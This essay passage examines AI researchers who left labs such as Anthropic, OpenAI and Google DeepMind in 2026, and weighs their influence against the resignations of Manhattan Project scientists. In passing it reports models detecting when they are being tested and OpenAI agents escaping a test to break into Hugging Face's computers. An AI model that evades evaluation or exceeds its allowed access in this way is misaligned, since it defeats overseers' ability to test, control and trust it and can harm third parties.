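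Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, presenting it as the more responsible lab, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Their departure withheld some talent from OpenAI but also gave it a strong competitor. The nearest nuclear parallel is Teller, who left Los Alamos in 1951 and helped get a second weapons laboratory opened the next year, though he wanted the work to go faster.

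Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations in February 2026 that had quite different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, told colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say what Anthropic had done wrong. He hoped to study poetry and was not moving to a rival. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay that criticised its advertising plans, which the company had already made public, and warned of the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

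Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026 over a military contract. In 2018, DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in 2025 Google dropped its own ban on weapons work, and in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. OpenAI made a deal, while Anthropic refused and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

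In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recounts writing 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures and sending them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. The staff never replied. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and hoped Dean would threaten to resign. On his newsletter, turntrout, he adds that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition asking Dean to fight. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

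Turner has not joined another AI company and wrote afterwards that he was unemployed. He later told the New York council that he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He left DeepMind because of the contract, however, not because of this risk. If he already held that view while working there as a safety researcher, he could reconcile it with the job.

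### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and drew far more attention than anyone before him. He was 27 and had spent three years researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) gives his reasons in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they must build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first because no competitor would be as careful.

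He did not accuse Anthropic of specific misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He mainly disclosed what his colleagues believed and what working with the models was like. He said the models now routinely detected when someone was testing them.

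Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The company was preparing to go public, at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Coxon could therefore tell sceptics, who have long argued that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

He kept shares in OpenAI, so he might have gained from damaging its main rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and the shares make that criticism more credible, if anything, because it could have lost him money.

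Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that the departing researcher had not explained what anyone was supposed to do. This seems a little unfair, since CTech reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He said he was leaving the industry, and he testified in New York a month later.

| Person | Left | Main objection | What leaving cost |
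|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Google, 2023 | Wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers | Little, at 75 |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Doubted that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly | Risked most of his family's wealth |
| Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | A world "in peril"; no specific charge | Leadership of a safety team |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising and manipulation | A research job |
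| Turner | Google DeepMind, 2026 | A Pentagon contract | A research job, with no new one to go to |
| Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | A race to superintelligence | Shares due to vest in two months |

Only Kokotajlo and Coxon clearly left because they thought a lab would lose control of its AI or handle it recklessly. Hinton shared the fear but did not blame his employer. Counting all six cases as protests against extinction risk would exaggerate how many insiders have quit over it.

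### People who declined

People who never joined a lab are harder to identify, because people rarely announce job offers they turn down. The clearer examples are people who refused particular work. Hinton left an American university for Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want Pentagon money. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature the company needed for military contracts, and they kept their jobs.

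Someone who declines the work also has less inside knowledge to share. A researcher who rejected an offer from Anthropic could not have told a city council how carefully the company's staff check their code. Meitner, who declined to work on the bomb, had the same disadvantage in 1945.

### What employers did

Google's staff won their biggest concession in 2018, when the company decided not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and published principles that ruled out weapons work. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter against the contract, and about a dozen had resigned. It is not known how much the resignations added to the effect of the letter. Google removed the ban on weapons work in 2025.

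In September 2026 the heads of several labs seemed to move towards Coxon's position. Days after he resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon may not have caused this shift. Two days before his posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling it absurd to race forward at all costs (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In July, more than 1,100 lab employees, or more than 1,300 according to Nolan, had asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

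Both statements followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in better explains why executives started to talk about slowing down than a resignation does. Talking about slowing down is also easier than doing it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

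### What lawmakers did

Members of Congress responded to Coxon's concerns, and their response was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from lab staff, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

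Some of this activity had started earlier. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

Coxon's sacrifice did not impress everyone. One senior Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee, partly so that their own staff would not have to learn about AI.

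The evidence that a departure influenced a legislature is stronger for the New York City Council. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify on October 5. He came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them too.

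The council was considering ten bills. One would require outside checks on some AI systems before anyone could use them in the city. Another, Menin's own, would give whistleblowers a share of AI companies' fines. She evidently had people like Coxon in mind. "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI," she said in a statement quoted in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

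Menin gave the whistleblowers too much credit. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced that their models had broken out of tests, and Chen notes that the hearing followed a string of such incidents. But Coxon did testify to something an outsider could not have known at first hand, that AI now wrote most of the labs' code and staff no longer checked it very carefully. Kokotajlo had left more than two years earlier, and a well-informed outsider could have said most of what he said about the Hugging Face break-in.

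In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit parent should keep control. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and two state attorneys general and did not mention the former employees, so the brief may have had no effect.

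### Why so many people heard Coxon

Lichtenberg compares the audiences for three resignation posts. Leike's drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about one million in its first two days, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Coxon was the most junior of the three, so rank evidently did not determine how much attention each post received. He also sacrificed less than Kokotajlo had been prepared to.

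Lichtenberg attributes the warning's reach partly to a change in public opinion. Most Americans had turned against new data centres since February 2026, mainly over electricity bills and local disruption, and were more willing to believe the worst about the industry. He also suggests that people shared the warning because everyone else was sharing it. A false claim can spread this way as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

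Publicity also helped. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere and doubts anyone expected such a large response.

View counts also do not measure how many people believed him. A proper test would give people the same warning from a current employee, a former employee who had lost money by leaving, and a former employee who had not. The climate experiments described earlier suggest that losing money would improve the speaker's credibility more than it would change listeners' views on policy.

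### Insiders who warned and stayed

Colleagues who did not leave also supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

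Hubinger probably did as much as Coxon to make the warning credible, because the person in charge of a company's alignment research is much harder to dismiss than a young engineer who spent four months there. Reuters took its headline from Hubinger's reply. When Sanders promised his bill, he cited "the very people building this technology". He did not mention that one of them had stopped, and it helped his argument more that the others were still building it.

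Franck's committee had to send its warning to officials in secret, whereas Hubinger could address the public within hours and still go back to work with Anthropic's newest models. Few of the bomb scientists could have spoken publicly and continued their work during the war.

His position raises the question of why he would help a company build something he thinks might kill everyone. He could answer that he works on preventing that outcome and that the company would continue without him. Whether or not people accept this, he had admitted his own part in the danger, and the experiments on hypocrisy suggest that such an admission protects a critic from much of the usual resentment.

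Those who left have given higher estimates of the danger than those who stayed. Coxon thinks it more likely than not that humanity loses control, and Turner puts the chance of a takeover at one in three, while Hubinger, who stayed, gives a figure of more than 10 percent. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control. These numbers are not strictly comparable because they answer different questions, but the pattern is what we would expect if the most worried people are the most likely to leave.

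Lambert distrusts all of these figures. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes the risk of cyberattacks and other AI disasters seriously. He also thinks many lab employees are out of touch and work with "a religious energy". If he is right about the employees, Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is weaker evidence than it looks, because they formed their opinions in the same company.

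### Should worried researchers work at the labs?

Supporters of working at a lab argue that someone will build these systems regardless, and that careful people should be among the builders. Safety researchers also need access to the newest models, since they cannot study how a system behaves without using it. OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will help them make later ones safe, which gives staff another reason to stay for the next model.

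Coxon thinks this reasoning keeps the race going. If each lab believes it is the most responsible, each has a reason to go faster than the others. He told Axios that colleagues sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that these fears helped justify pressing ahead.

Turner's objection is more practical. To people who say they stay to steer their company, he replies, "What steering?" The Pentagon contract crossed about as clear a line as Google's staff were likely to face, yet as far as he could tell they did not win a single binding provision. He adds that people who sign a pledge and then stay when their company breaks it teach others to ignore the next pledge.

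Turner had good reason to be disappointed, but a single negotiation is limited evidence. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He is guessing when he says that Dean never threatened to resign and that a threat would have worked. The government had also just punished Anthropic for refusing, so this was an unusually hard test of what employees could achieve.

Anthropic's refusal counts partly against him, because people inside a lab held to a limit, although they were the ones running the company. The Pentagon then got much of what it wanted from OpenAI and Google, so a whole company turned out to be replaceable, as Ulam said a single physicist was.

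Whether a researcher should leave probably also depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, his work added to it. Hubinger's research is meant to reduce that danger. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for someone in Coxon's position, although good safety research may also help a lab sell its products and recruit idealistic staff.

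Turner no longer expects much from individual conscience. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because he found that well-meaning people "just don't do it reliably".

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Several people have compared AI researchers with the scientists of the Manhattan Project. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) writes that the bomb's scientists were deeply concerned almost from the start but felt powerless to impose limits, and that AI researchers are now raising similar alarms. Judging by Rotblat's recollections, most of the earlier scientists were less troubled than Posner suggests. AI researchers have objected earlier and in much larger numbers.

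AI researchers work for private companies, which makes leaving easier and probably more effective than it was for nuclear scientists. Rotblat needed a security officer's permission to go. A company that is about to sell shares has to worry about what its former staff tell investors, customers and possible recruits. Researchers who leave can also keep their access to officials, which Oppenheimer lost along with his clearance. Menin sought out Coxon because Coxon had resigned. But inside knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Rotblat could still explain the Bikini bomb nine years after he left Los Alamos, whereas someone who leaves a lab today may know little about the models it builds next year.

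AI researchers can speak out immediately, so those who leave can get credit for it, as Rotblat could not, but they also have less need to leave. Hinton felt that he had to resign before he could talk freely, but Hubinger and Marks did not. The labs' own warnings also make those of departing researchers somewhat less novel. Anthropic told prospective investors that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times.

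AI researchers who leave before their shares vest visibly give up money, which makes leaving a stronger signal of sincerity. Rotblat could not have shown his sincerity this way, because the bomb's scientists did not own part of Los Alamos. The signal is much weaker from someone who has already collected their shares, and unvested shares are also a powerful reason to stay. Confidentiality agreements weaken the case for leaving, because a researcher who cannot describe the danger has less to offer the public afterward. Menin's bill would encourage people to come forward despite the risks, but anyone who could collect part of a fine would find it harder to prove that they had no financial motive.

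Competition among several labs weakens the case for leaving any one of them. A researcher who quits can be working for a rival within weeks, as Leike was, and one who leaves AI altogether may let a competitor get ahead. These competitors are real, unlike the German bomb, and OpenAI and Anthropic can see each other's products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also talking about real companies when he said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", though he could not know what China would do if America offered to stop. A joint refusal across labs would address this problem better than separate resignations, but it would need many more people.

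No event has removed the AI labs' main reason for continuing, the way Germany's failure to build a bomb removed Rotblat's. The Hugging Face break-in might have served as a warning to stop, and OpenAI did pause some of its work, but by August 28 it was training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Without an obvious moment to leave, a worried researcher can always wait for the next incident, which weakens the case for leaving on any given day. This is a good reason for researchers to decide in advance what they would find intolerable and to tell somebody, although the case of Google's pledge-signers shows that even a written promise may not be enough.

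AI is also starting to do the research itself. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The more of the work AI does, the less a lab loses when people leave. Suppose a project would take 24 months and a tenth of the human researchers quit without replacement. The delay would be about 2.7 months if people were doing all the work, about 1.3 months if AI was doing half of it and carried on unaffected, and about a week if AI was doing nine tenths. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any lab.

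The delay would be longer if AI systems had to wait for people to choose experiments or allocate computing power. Lambert thinks these bottlenecks will last, in which case individual researchers will keep more of their influence. Still, anyone who hopes to slow a lab by withholding labour probably has a better chance now than in a few years. But as fewer people check the work, each remaining person who understands it becomes more valuable as a witness to what the lab does, which is a reason for some of them to stay.

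### An AI version of Pugwash

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are probably the closest thing to Pugwash for AI. Scientists from China and the West held the first meeting in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The participants cited Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent.

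Hinton later took part, but most of the participants were professors who had no job at a frontier lab to give up. As at Pugwash, they were there because of their scientific reputations and, in some cases, their connections to governments. But Artsimovich could take an argument about missile defence back to the government that controlled the missiles, whereas a scientist who wants to slow frontier AI has to persuade several companies as well as a government.

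Scientific organisations can also become too timid to act. Turner lobbied the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support Anthropic against the Pentagon. He recalls that members at its conference backed a statement almost unanimously by a show of hands, but that the promised vote never took place. Rotblat's British Atomic Scientists Association had a similar problem in the late 1940s.
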